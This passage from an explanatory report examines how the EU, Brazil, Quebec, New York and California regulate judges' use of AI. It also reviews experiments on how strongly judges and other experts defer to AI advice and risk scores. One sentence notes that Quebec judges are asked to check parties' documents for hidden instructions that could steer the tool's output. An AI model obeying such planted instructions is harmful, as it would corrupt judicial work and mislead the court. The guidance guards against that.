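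Under Article 6(3), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a listed system is exempt from those duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improving work that a person has already finished, and detecting patterns in past decisions. It never applies to a system that profiles people.

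The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies these provisions to court tools. Systems that draft the reasoning or outcome of a judgment are high-risk, as are systems that read the facts of a case and pick the relevant precedents. Keyword search engines and tools that arrange events in the evidence chronologically without evaluating them are not high-risk. Style editors for finished judgments qualify for the exemption. So do programs that compare a judge's completed draft with the file and point out factual questions the draft has missed, provided they don't suggest the answers.

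The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, classify a product with several functions as a whole. In one example, a system extracts facts from similar claims, finds earlier decisions and proposes text for the ruling. The first function alone could be exempt as preparatory, but the combined system is high-risk. This stops vendors from escaping the rules by describing a drafting tool as a bundle of harmless modules. The examples are only guidance, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

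The duties for these systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the duties for the listed uses, including judicial AI, to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, a European court that uses a drafting tool without the Act's safeguards does not break the high-risk rules, but national procedural law and data protection law still apply.

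General-purpose chatbots are hard to classify because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its vendor intended, and nobody designed ChatGPT for drafting judgments. Under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes such a system for a high-risk use takes on the vendor's duties. A court that officially adopted a chatbot for drafting would probably take on those duties. It is less clear what happens when one judge uses a chatbot for drafting without telling anyone.

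Brazil's resolution is already in force, and its annex sorts AI functions by risk. Summarising documents is low-risk if a person supervises it. Assessing evidence and concluding how a legal rule or precedent applies to specific facts are both high-risk. Producing text to help a judge write a decision is low-risk if the judge supervises and finalises it and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. The same draft can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether the judge or the tool chose the result.

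Brazilian judges may subscribe to a commercial chatbot themselves if their court offers no suitable tool, but neither they nor the courts may use private or external language models for high-risk purposes. A judge can comply when telling a commercial chatbot to draft an order granting the claim for reasons the judge gives, but not when uploading the case file and asking who should win.

Quebec's guidelines restrict AI use more tightly but have less legal force. The province's four levels of court announced them as recommendations on 4 September 2026 (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026). The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* recomm 
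end that judges not use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or credibility, writing any of the analytical reasons, or even proofreading a draft judgment. Judges may consider using AI for strictly descriptive summaries, finding information in a specific document, and chronologies of events they have already identified.

The guidelines separate descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said and in what order, from normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. Only a judge should do the second. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to summaries, because every summary leaves something out. An auditor could compare the summary with the original. A summary that gives every numbered argument a sentence, in the original order, is close to descriptive. Picking out "the main arguments" is normative because it requires a judgment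 about relevance.

The three regimes would treat Judge Rodriguez's working methods differently. He uses a tool to build a timeline of a case from all the filings, which is probably outside the EU's high-risk category and low-risk in Brazil. In Quebec it would go beyond the guidelines, because the tool would be choosing the events. Asking the tool to pick out statements that look discriminatory is more serious everywhere. It would probably be high-risk in the EU and Brazil because it evaluates evidence, and in Quebec it is plainly normative selection.

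### Lines drawn by tool, data and person

New York's policy has a general ban on using AI tools for the decision-making tasks that a judge is ethically obliged to perform. It doesn't list those tasks, so most of the rules that an auditor can check concern other things. Judges and staff may use only products on an approved list, must complete training before using them, and must thoroughly review whatever the tool produces.

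An auditor needs to check the task as well as whether the product is on the approved list. The October 2025 list includes Microsoft's Copilot Chat and the free version of ChatGPT, but the policy also warns that general-purpose AI programs are unsuitable for legal research and legal writing. A New York judge could therefore use an approved product and keep confidential material out of it, but still use it for legal research against the policy's advice.

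In California, whether a use is permitted depends first on who is using the tool. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains a binding rule, 10.430, and an advisory standard, 10.80. The rule requires every court that allows generative AI to have a policy covering its use by staff for any purpose and by judges for tasks outside their role in deciding cases. The standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. A staff attorney who drafts a ruling with AI *must* therefore take reasonable steps to verify it, whereas a judge who drafts the same ruling with the same tool *should* do so but is not required to.

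This arrangement may reflect a reluctance to interfere with how judges decide cases, but it puts the strictest rules on the people with the least power over the outcome. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot of Learned Hand are covered by the advisory standard when they use the tool to decide motions. Neither text restricts which judicial tasks AI may perform, though judges must follow the state's code of judicial ethics and a court may set tighter limits. A court's local policy is therefore likely to matter more to an auditor in California than the statewide rule.

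### Whether judges have to tell the parties

A party who doesn't know that a judge used AI can hardly object to it. June 2026 amendments to a California bill, SB 574, would have required judges in civil and criminal cases to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft an order, had relied on generative AI, according to the Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee*. The governor signed the bill on 30 September without that requirement. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) instead directs the Judicial Council, which makes the state's court rules, to revisit standard 10.80 publicly and revise it as necessary.

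Lawyers face a stricter disclosure rule than judges. Under the new law, they must disclose their use of generative AI for every document they submit to a court. Arbitrators may not delegate any part of their decision-making to it, or rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties. Judges need only consider disclosure when they use AI to create content for the public. The rule for court staff and for judges' administrative work is firmer, but it applies only when a published work consists entirely of AI output, so rewriting one sentence appears to be enough to avoid it.

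Elsewhere, judges mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose AI use. Brazilian judges may mention AI assistance in a decision or leave it out. Quebec's guidelines don't require disclosure, but they include an optional self-assessment in which judges consider whether their use of AI would damage public confidence if it were disclosed. New York's policy doesn't require disclosure to the parties. The EU will be stricter once its duties for high-risk AI systems apply, because courts will have to inform people when such a system helps to make decisions about them.

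The arguments against mandatory disclosure are that losing parties would argue about the tool instead of the merits, and that judges might avoid harmless uses to save themselves trouble. A general notice that "AI may have assisted" would achieve little, but a one-sentence statement of what the AI did, such as "AI prepared a summary of the briefs", would give a party something specific to check.

### Who has to audit, and what

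Of these regimes, only Brazil's requires regular audits of court AI by name.

| Rules | Force for judges' work on cases | Audit or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Vendor assesses its own system; court monitors the system in use and keeps its logs |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Binding | Regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk tools; periodic review of low-risk tools |
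| Quebec guidelines | Advisory | None required |
| New York interim policy | Binding | None required; the technology division approves products |
| California rule 10.430 and standard 10.80 | Advisory for judges, binding for staff | None required |

In Brazil, a court that develops or buys a high-risk system must continuously assess its effects on fundamental rights and publish the conclusions. Courts must report harmful incidents to a national committee within 72 hours. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders can read the audit reports and ask the committee to consider an audit when there are signs that a tool has violated rights. This arrangement comes closest to an examination by someone able to report failures. Courts still partly police themselves, because each court classifies its own tools, although the committee can reclassify them. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, defenders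 and civil society may speak on the committee but not vote.

According to the resolution's preamble, audits should cover security, data protection, performance, robustness, bias and legal compliance. The preamble doesn't list how often judges adopt wrong outputs or how many errors they catch. The committee sets the audit method and could add both measures. Without them, a Brazilian court could pass its audits even if its judges signed whatever the tool produced.

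The EU's checks on judicial AI will be lighter than the label "high-risk" suggests, because the vendor assesses its own system before sale, with no outside examiner. The court must then follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. As a public body, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. Few appeals finish within six months, so a court that keeps logs only for the minimum period might delete evidence before a party needs it.

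UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2025) are voluntary, so they can't make a use lawful or unlawful. Their principles include human oversight and auditability. They are most useful to an auditor in countries whose courts have no AI rules of their own, where they provide a published standard that neither the court nor the vendor wrote.

### One tool under two sets of rules

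Suppose a court buys a commercial tool that summarises the parties' briefs, ranks their arguments by strength, and drafts a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that a judge shows the parties before a hearing. The tool runs on the vendor's language model, so Brazil's ban on external models for high-risk purposes applies.

| Function | Brazil | Quebec | Evidence to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the briefs | Low-risk; allowed with human supervision | Possible if strictly descriptive and fully verified | The summary beside the briefs; a record of who checked it |
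| Rank the arguments | Probably high-risk; not allowed with this tool | Not recommended | The ranking instructions; whether the judge saw the ranking |
| Draft the ruling after the judge has chosen the outcome | Low-risk; allowed | Not recommended for the reasons or outcome | The judge's instructions and the time they were given |
| Draft the ruling and propose the outcome | High-risk; not allowed with this tool | Not recommended | The first request for a draft; any earlier note by the judge |

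Even summarising with AI is subject to conditions. Before using the tool, a Quebec judge should remove confidential and identifying information and check documents from the parties for hidden instructions that could influence the output. In Brazil, a judge may put sealed material into an external tool only if the material is anonymised or otherwise properly protected.

Ranking arguments is the hardest function to classify, and Brazil's annex doesn't mention it. Sorting arguments by how often similar ones have succeeded looks like the statistical analysis of decisions that the annex treats as low-risk, but sorting them by how well they fit the facts of the case comes close to a conclusion about how the law applies, which is high-risk. The auditor therefore has to find out how the tool produces the ranking, and the vendor may be unwilling or unable to explain it.

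The court could solve the problem in Brazil, where each function has its own category, by keeping the summaries and switching off the ranking, provided judges gave the outcome before requesting a draft. The product would still be high-risk in the EU because the drafting function alone makes it so.

The functions that worry rule-makers most are sometimes easier for the parties to challenge than others. A tentative ruling goes to both sides, whose lawyers can attack its reasoning at the hearing. Nobody outside chambers sees the tool's ranking of the arguments, so the judge may spend little time on the one ranked last without the side that made it ever finding out.

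### Whether "assist" and "decide" can be separated

All of these rules assume that a tool can help a judge without making the decision, which critics can reasonably doubt. A judge given a persuasive draft needs reasons only to reject it, while without a draft they would need reasons for any outcome. A summary can also steer the result by giving one side's best point half a sentence. In both cases, the judge can read the text, agree, sign, and honestly say that the decision was their own. If so, a rule that "the judge remains responsible" establishes who is accountable but is little evidence of who made the decision.

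The order in which a judge works leaves evidence. If a judge's note that the motion should fail has an earlier timestamp than the first request to the tool, the tool did not suggest that outcome. If there is no earlier note and the first request is "which side should win?", the judge asked the tool for an outcome before recording one. Quebec's optional self-assessment asks judges whether they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, and whether they kept a record of it. A log would also show Judge Schlegel's routine, in which the prompts forbid the model to take a position.

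Drafting order is limited evidence of who made the decision. A judge can write a one-line note to satisfy the rule and then adopt whatever the tool's draft concludes, while a judge who wrote nothing down may have thought about the case for a week. The note also protects only the judge's choice of outcome, and the reasons often matter more to later cases. If the judge wrote "deny" and the tool supplied the legal ground, the tool made the part of the decision that other courts will follow.

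The logs may not show whether a use was low-risk or high-risk, because that depends on whether the judge or the tool chose the result. Brazilian courts must automatically record when AI helped to write a decision, but the resolution also directs them to buy systems that can delete users' prompts or avoid storing them. A log without prompts would show only that a judge used AI on a ruling. Keeping the prompts also has a drawback, since they reveal how a judge was thinking.

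The critics are right that no record can show how far the tool influenced a judge's thinking. Courts can still enforce a narrower rule requiring judges to record the outcome and the main reason before they ask for a draft. An auditor could check compliance in every case, and the rule would catch the most obvious form of delegation. However, a judge who complied might still change the outcome after reading a persuasive draft.

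## Controlled experiments: how far AI advice moves a decision

A judge who writes down a decision, reads an AI draft and then changes the decision may have corrected a real mistake or been swayed by persuasive text. Court files rarely show which of these happened. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what advice each person sees and when. They can also give deliberately wrong advice, which a court could not do in a real case.

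### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest design randomly assigns people to decide the same cases with or without AI advice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a consistent difference between their decisions comes from the advice. Other experiments give everyone advice and vary whether it is right. Researchers can also ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise. This shows who changed their mind, but it may change how people think, because they have already committed to an answer.

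The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the decision matches the AI output. The share of decisions switched is how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions about reoffending in 7% of cases. Such a low figure is hard to interpret, because people who already agree with the advice have no reason to change their answer.

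When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to the advice:

w = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a judge puts the risk that a defendant will miss court at 40%, sees a score of 80% and settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the score, and 1 means the judge adopted it. The weight doesn't measure whether the judge was wise to change the estimate.

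For that, researchers need two rates of appropriate reliance: how often people accept right outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counting only cases in which the advice could have changed the result. They measure how often people who were wrong at first switched to the tool's right answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the tool was wrong. Ideally both rates would be 100%.

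Accepting and rejecting advice are harder to define when a person chats with a language model and then writes something. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes one solution. The researchers put plausible false information into a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it influenced what participants submitted. Participants also had a search engine, so they could have checked the chatbot's answers.

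### Two judges with the same agreement rate

In this hypothetical example, two judges each decide 200 motions with the help of a tool that recommends granting or denying each one. The tool is right on 180 motions and wrong on 20.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 180 | 171 (95%) | 180 (100%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 5 |
| Agreement rate | 92.5% | 92.5% |
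| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 6 (30%) | 15 (75%) |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 177 | 195 |

Both judges have the same agreement rate, each agreeing with the tool in 185 cases, but Judge B makes 18 more correct decisions. Judge A catches six of the tool's mistakes but wrongly rejects nine correct outputs, which leaves Judge A with three fewer correct decisions than the 180 a judge would get by approving every output unread.

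The table still doesn't show how many of Judge A's mistakes the tool caused. Suppose Judge A first decided the 20 cases without the tool and got 11 right. After seeing the tool's wrong recommendations, Judge A kept the right answer in six of those 11 cases and abandoned it in five. The tool therefore caused five of the 14 wrong decisions, and Judge A would have made the other nine anyway. By the stricter measure, Judge A resisted wrong advice in six of 11 cases, or 55%.

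Rates based on 20 wrong outputs are also imprecise. At the 95% confidence level, Judge A's true rate of rejecting wrong outputs could be from about 12% to 54%, and Judge B's from about 51% to 91%. A court that wanted 100 wrong outputs from this tool would need about 1,000 ordinary cases. Researchers usually save time by making the advice wrong more often, but that may make participants more suspicious of it.

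### Wrong advice about guilt

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two early experiments on wrong AI advice in criminal cases. The researchers invented the AI system's assessments so they could decide when it would be wrong.

In the first experiment, 150 lay people from Spain judged three defendants, accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each case, they read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicting them in the third. About half the participants saw the AI's rating before judging. The others judged first, then saw the rating and chose whether to confirm or change their judgment.

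In the third case, 66% of the participants who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. When asked to confirm or change the wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 participants adopted it, while 67 chose "medium", the only other incorrect option. The wrong advice seems to have made people unsure more often than it convinced them, so an auditor who counted only agreement with the AI would have missed most of the harm.

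In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's rating was wrong in three cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among participants who had not seen the wrong rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. The cases were deliberately clear, and a shift of about ten points would matter most in a close case.

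Correct advice appeared to help in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second. Agudo and colleagues suggest that correct advice is less beneficial than it may seem, while incorrect advice is harmful. The easy cases probably explain part of this imbalance, because people who can already see the answer gain little from being told it.

### Experiments with language models

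Very few experiments have tested how judges, clerks or practising lawyers respond to right and wrong outputs from a language model. The national trial of JudgeGPT involved sitting judges, but it varied their access to the tool and their training, not whether its answers were right. Most controlled experiments on legal work use law students. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one recent study with practising lawyers. That study had four participants and found large time savings, but it did not measure changes in accuracy.

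Worledge and colleagues' own experiment is the closest to court work. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who never responded to the lawsuit. Staff at the Los Angeles County Superior Court receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year, and research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 granted requests and found that the court should have refused 4% outright. Another part of the audit found that 10% of the cases had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award.

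The researchers built an assistant that checks each file against seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the date of the last payment. It recommends an answer for each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement than students without it, and 25.9% faster.

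An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), gives more detailed results, including for the requirement that the plaintiff not ask for more in the request for judgment than in the original complaint. Accuracy on this requirement was 90% with and without the assistant. Students with the assistant caught 18 of the 19 defects, while those without it caught 11, but they also wrongly rejected about 20 valid requests instead of about 14, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy. A missed defect can leave an absent defendant owing too much, while a wrong rejection delays the company that is collecting the debt.

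On two other requirements, students with the assistant caught slightly fewer defects than those without it (67% against 75% for the debtor's address, and 76% against 82% for the balance owed). Each difference amounts to no more than two cases, so it may be chance. Overall accuracy on both requirements rose because students with the assistant rejected fewer valid requests, so the accuracy figures alone would not have shown any real decline in catching defects.

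The students were right about the date of last payment 78% of the time without the assistant and 88% of the time with it. The assistant alone was right 86% of the time, which suggests that the students corrected some of its mistakes rather than simply copying it. The comparison slightly favors the faster group, because the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied when time ran out, so a slow reviewer could miss a defect.

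The best recent experiment on professionals comes from medicine. Chanda and colleagues asked 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with cited sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

When physicians were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to the tool's answer 64.3% of the time. When the tool was wrong, they still gave up a right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35.4%). The lower rate shows that they used some judgment about when to follow the tool. A similar test with judges would need legal questions with undisputed answers, so it would leave out much of what judges decide.

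### Whether it matters that the advice comes from AI

In all these experiments, people may follow wrong advice because it sounds reasonable, and they might have followed the same advice from a colleague just as readily. Researchers test whether people defer to the AI itself by keeping the advice the same and changing only its stated source.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had assigned the score. The experts could revise it. When the score was too harsh, their final marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they believed it came from an AI rather than a person. This difference did not appear when the score was too lenient. If judges behaved the same way, they would correct an overstated estimate of a defendant's risk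 less when it came from an AI tool than when it came from a probation officer.

Two sentencing experiments found no such preference. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025), 1,735 Japanese adults acted as jurors in a murder case. A judge and an AI gave opposite recommendations, one for prison and one for a suspended sentence, and the researchers varied which of them recommended prison. A second experiment with 1,731 people used a different murder. Participants did not side more with the judge or the AI in either experiment, even when the defendant had a sympathetic reason for the killing. They may have given both opinions equal weight or ignored both. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because every participant saw two conflicting recommendations.

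### Asking judges to decide first

A common proposal is that judges should reach their own decision before they see the AI's. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, this helped at first, but most of the gain disappeared once participants saw the AI's rating. In the case where the rating was wrong, 66% of those who judged first were right before they saw it. Only 43% were right afterward, which was not significantly better than the 34% among participants who had seen the rating from the start. In the second experiment, 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's rating, compared with 30% of the others.

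Agudo and colleagues describe earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's estimate made more accurate final predictions than people who saw it first or never saw it. In another, people had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, but still followed it sometimes.

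All 46 physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also answered first, but they still gave up right answers, so deciding first is unlikely to be enough on its own. It is still worth doing, because an auditor can then count how often judges switch and ask independent lawyers whether the switches were improvements.

Agudo and colleagues would go further and have the AI check the person instead of the person checking the AI. The judge would decide, the tool would point out possible mistakes, and a third person or a committee would examine any disagreement. This could work for a small number of serious cases, but it would be expensive for a court that spends four minutes on each file.

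Banning AI until the judge has decided could also have a drawback. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomized trial at the University of Minnesota in which law students used AI to combine legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. Students who used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) cautions that AI can be counterproductive when it replaces careful reasoning entirely. Experienced judges are in a different position from students learning a new area of law, but the result suggests that a rule should let judges see a timeline or a collection of authorities before they decide, and withhold any proposed outcome until afterward.

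### Explanations that judges ignored

Another remedy is to show judges why a tool gave its answer, so they can recognise bad advice. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested this with eight sitting judges in two American states. The judges all worked in districts that used the PSA and had served an average of 16 years on the bench.

The researchers gave the judges invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. Each judge saw the defendant's record, the charge and the recommendation based on the PSA, and thought aloud while deciding whether to release the defendant. The researchers then showed the judge a counterfactual explanation, which lists small changes to the defendant's record that would have changed the recommendation. For example, one fewer missed court date might have led to a less restrictive recommendation. If a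 trivial change has a large effect, the judge has a reason to trust the recommendation less.

The judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Some asked for details about a pending charge that didn't exist. One judge, shown a list of changes that would make the recommendation stricter and another that would make it more lenient, asked which list described the man. In a real hearing, a judge who misunderstood this way could jail someone because of a conviction they never had.

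When the researchers made clear that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally ignored them, because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges a fuller presentation on what the explanations meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could describe the explanations correctly, but they still did not use them. Only one judge said that a large enough jump in the recommendation would raise doubts about the underlying mathematics.

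Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may explain the result. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but they don't ask what they would decide if the defendant were someone else. With only eight judges, the study can't show how common this reaction is, but it does show that an accurate explanation can fail to have the effect its designers expected, even when its readers are well trained.

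### Explanations that people can check

Worledge and colleagues distinguish explanations that describe a model's reasoning from those that let users check the answer. In earlier research they review, free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while verifiable evidence sometimes helped. Their assistant therefore quotes the case file and links each quotation to its page. Both versions of the study compare students who had the whole assistant with students who worked without it, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to the quotations alone.

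The physicians' results show how citations can backfire:

| | Physician thought a citation supported the tool | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Tool wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the citations were. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been more willing to see the source as supporting it. The pattern is still worrying for courts, because a real precedent that a draft misrepresents looks much like good support. Whether reviewers notice such errors in a full draft is a separate question from whether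 they follow a recommendation.

### Warnings and stated uncertainty

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings in *Loomis*, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether warnings work. The most relevant is the experiment in which participants changed only 7% of their predictions. According to Agudo and colleagues, its researchers told participants that the program was right 68% of the time, and thought this might explain why so few followed it. But all the participants were told this, and all made their own predictions before seeing the program's, so either could be the reason. A direct test would give judges identical scores and attach the *Loomis* warnings to a randomly chosen half of the scores.

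A general warning may also make judges trust right outputs less. Suppose a warning makes Judge A from the invented example ten percentage points less likely to accept any output, right or wrong. Judge A would then accept 153 right outputs instead of 171 and reject eight wrong ones instead of six. Right decisions would fall from 177 to 161. When a tool is usually right, a warning helps only if it makes judges more suspicious of the wrong outputs specifically.

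Showing the tool's uncertainty in each case could do that, but only if the tool is less certain when it is wrong, and language models often aren't. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked chatbots for verdicts under Indian contract law and for their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The high-confidence error rate, which counts wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9, was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules from before the law was amended, with an average confidence of 9.1.

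Displaying such a number to a judge would probably make deference worse. A court could instead show the error rate it had measured for that kind of task, or ask the tool the same question several times and show whether the answers differ. Repeated answers would not reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as applying a repealed statute, so this method would need its own experiment before a court relied on it.

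### From short cases to courtrooms

Agudo and colleagues used lay participants partly because earlier research had found that lay people and professionals respond to algorithms in similar ways. One judge in Yacoby and colleagues' study described accepting the PSA's recommendation when the score was very high or very low, and looking more closely at scores in between. An earlier experiment had found the same pattern in lay people. Judges are also open to some of the same influences as lay people. In *invisible judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge, points to a study in which 167 federal magistrate judges showed anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they see.

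Judges may also be harder to influence because they have experience, professional pride and, in many cases, doubts about the tool. One judge in the PSA study reported never looking at the recommendations in court and considered the PSA invalid for domestic violence cases. Evidence from real courts suggests that risk scores have modest effects on decisions. But judges do not always describe their own habits consistently. Two of those who said they concentrated on the facts of the case also described deferring to the recommendation in some circumstances.

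The cases used in an experiment may matter more than the people who take part. Participants in Agudo and colleagues' experiment read a few statements that all supported the same conclusion. The debt files average 55 pages, and a judge at a bail hearing also sees the defendant and hears the lawyers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments usually leave out the mass of irrelevant information found in real cases. Its effect on deference is hard to predict, because a confusing file makes a good recommendation more useful and a bad one harder to recognise.

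An experiment's design can also change how people behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) models judges whose willingness to follow a risk score depends on how the experiment is run, for example how many of their cases come with a score. Agudo and colleagues' AI was wrong one time in three, which gave participants good reason to become suspicious. A court tool that is wrong one time in 50 gives its users much less practice at rejecting mistakes. The students in Worledge and colleagues' study used the assistant for a few hours, but people may become more trusting or more sceptical over months. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before it adopts the tool permanently.

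Finally, most of these measures need a right answer, and many judicial decisions don't have one. Two careful judges may set different bail for the same defendant. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that avoids this problem. The researchers varied which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw for an application and kept everything else the same. If the choice of score changes the decision, the score has influenced the reviewer, even if no one can say which decision was right. A court could do the same with closed cases by giving each judge one of two competent drafts that reach opposite results and comparing how many judges in each group rule for the plaintiff.

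## Court records and trials: do judges follow risk scores?

Risk scores are the best-documented case of deference in courts, because courts record both what the judge decided and whether the defendant later missed court or faced new charges. Sometimes a judge defers openly. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the prosecution wanted a $300 cash bond and the defense asked for release on a signature. Asmus, the official hearing the case, called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

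The file usually shows only that the decision matched the score. Judges may cite a score to defend a decision they would have made without it, which raises the agreement rate even though they did not defer to the score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, finds that the judges cited scores selectively to justify harsher decisions.

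### The missing outcomes

It is harder still to find out whether following the score led to better decisions. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30, and 14 of those released miss court. The 30 in jail could not miss court, so the court's records don't show how many would have missed it if released. Most would have if the judge chose them well, and about six would have if the judge chose at random.

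Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Detained defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something the score doesn't include, such as a threat made in the courtroom. Assuming that the detained defendants would have behaved like the others if released may therefore not solve the problem.

If a court assigns cases at random, comparing judges partly gets around the problem. Say a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom nine miss court, and a lenient judge releases 80 of a similar 100, of whom 17 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, eight of the extra 20 defendants miss court, so the strict judge was detaining people with about a 40% risk of doing so. The comparison doesn't show the risk for the 20 defendants whom both judges detain.

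Researchers can also randomize whether the judge sees the score, which is what happened in Dane County.

### How the Dane County trial worked

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and was the first to randomize whether judges received a risk score in real criminal cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout showed the defendant's PSA scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into one group.

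The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a written promise to return. In both groups the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and heard from the lawyers. The lawyers saw the printout in every case where the judge did, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments.

The most detailed analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, all decided by one judge. The table uses the paper's counts for each group.

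| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Signature bonds in total | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

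The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when shown the risk score and in 69.9% when not shown it, so most of the agreement does not reflect deference. Seeing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. That is about one in five of the roughly 30% of cases in which the judge would otherwise have disagreed, and the judge still overrode the recommendation in 24.5% of cases with a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put agreement among judges who saw the score at 70%, but that is the rate for cases without it.

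A court that tracked only its overall bail rate would have concluded that the score had no effect. As the bottom row of the table shows, the judge ordered exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, because the score made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes offset each other.

### Whether the score improved decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond. Only the first kind can be seen in the records, but the researchers could still calculate how much *change* there was in how often the second occurred.

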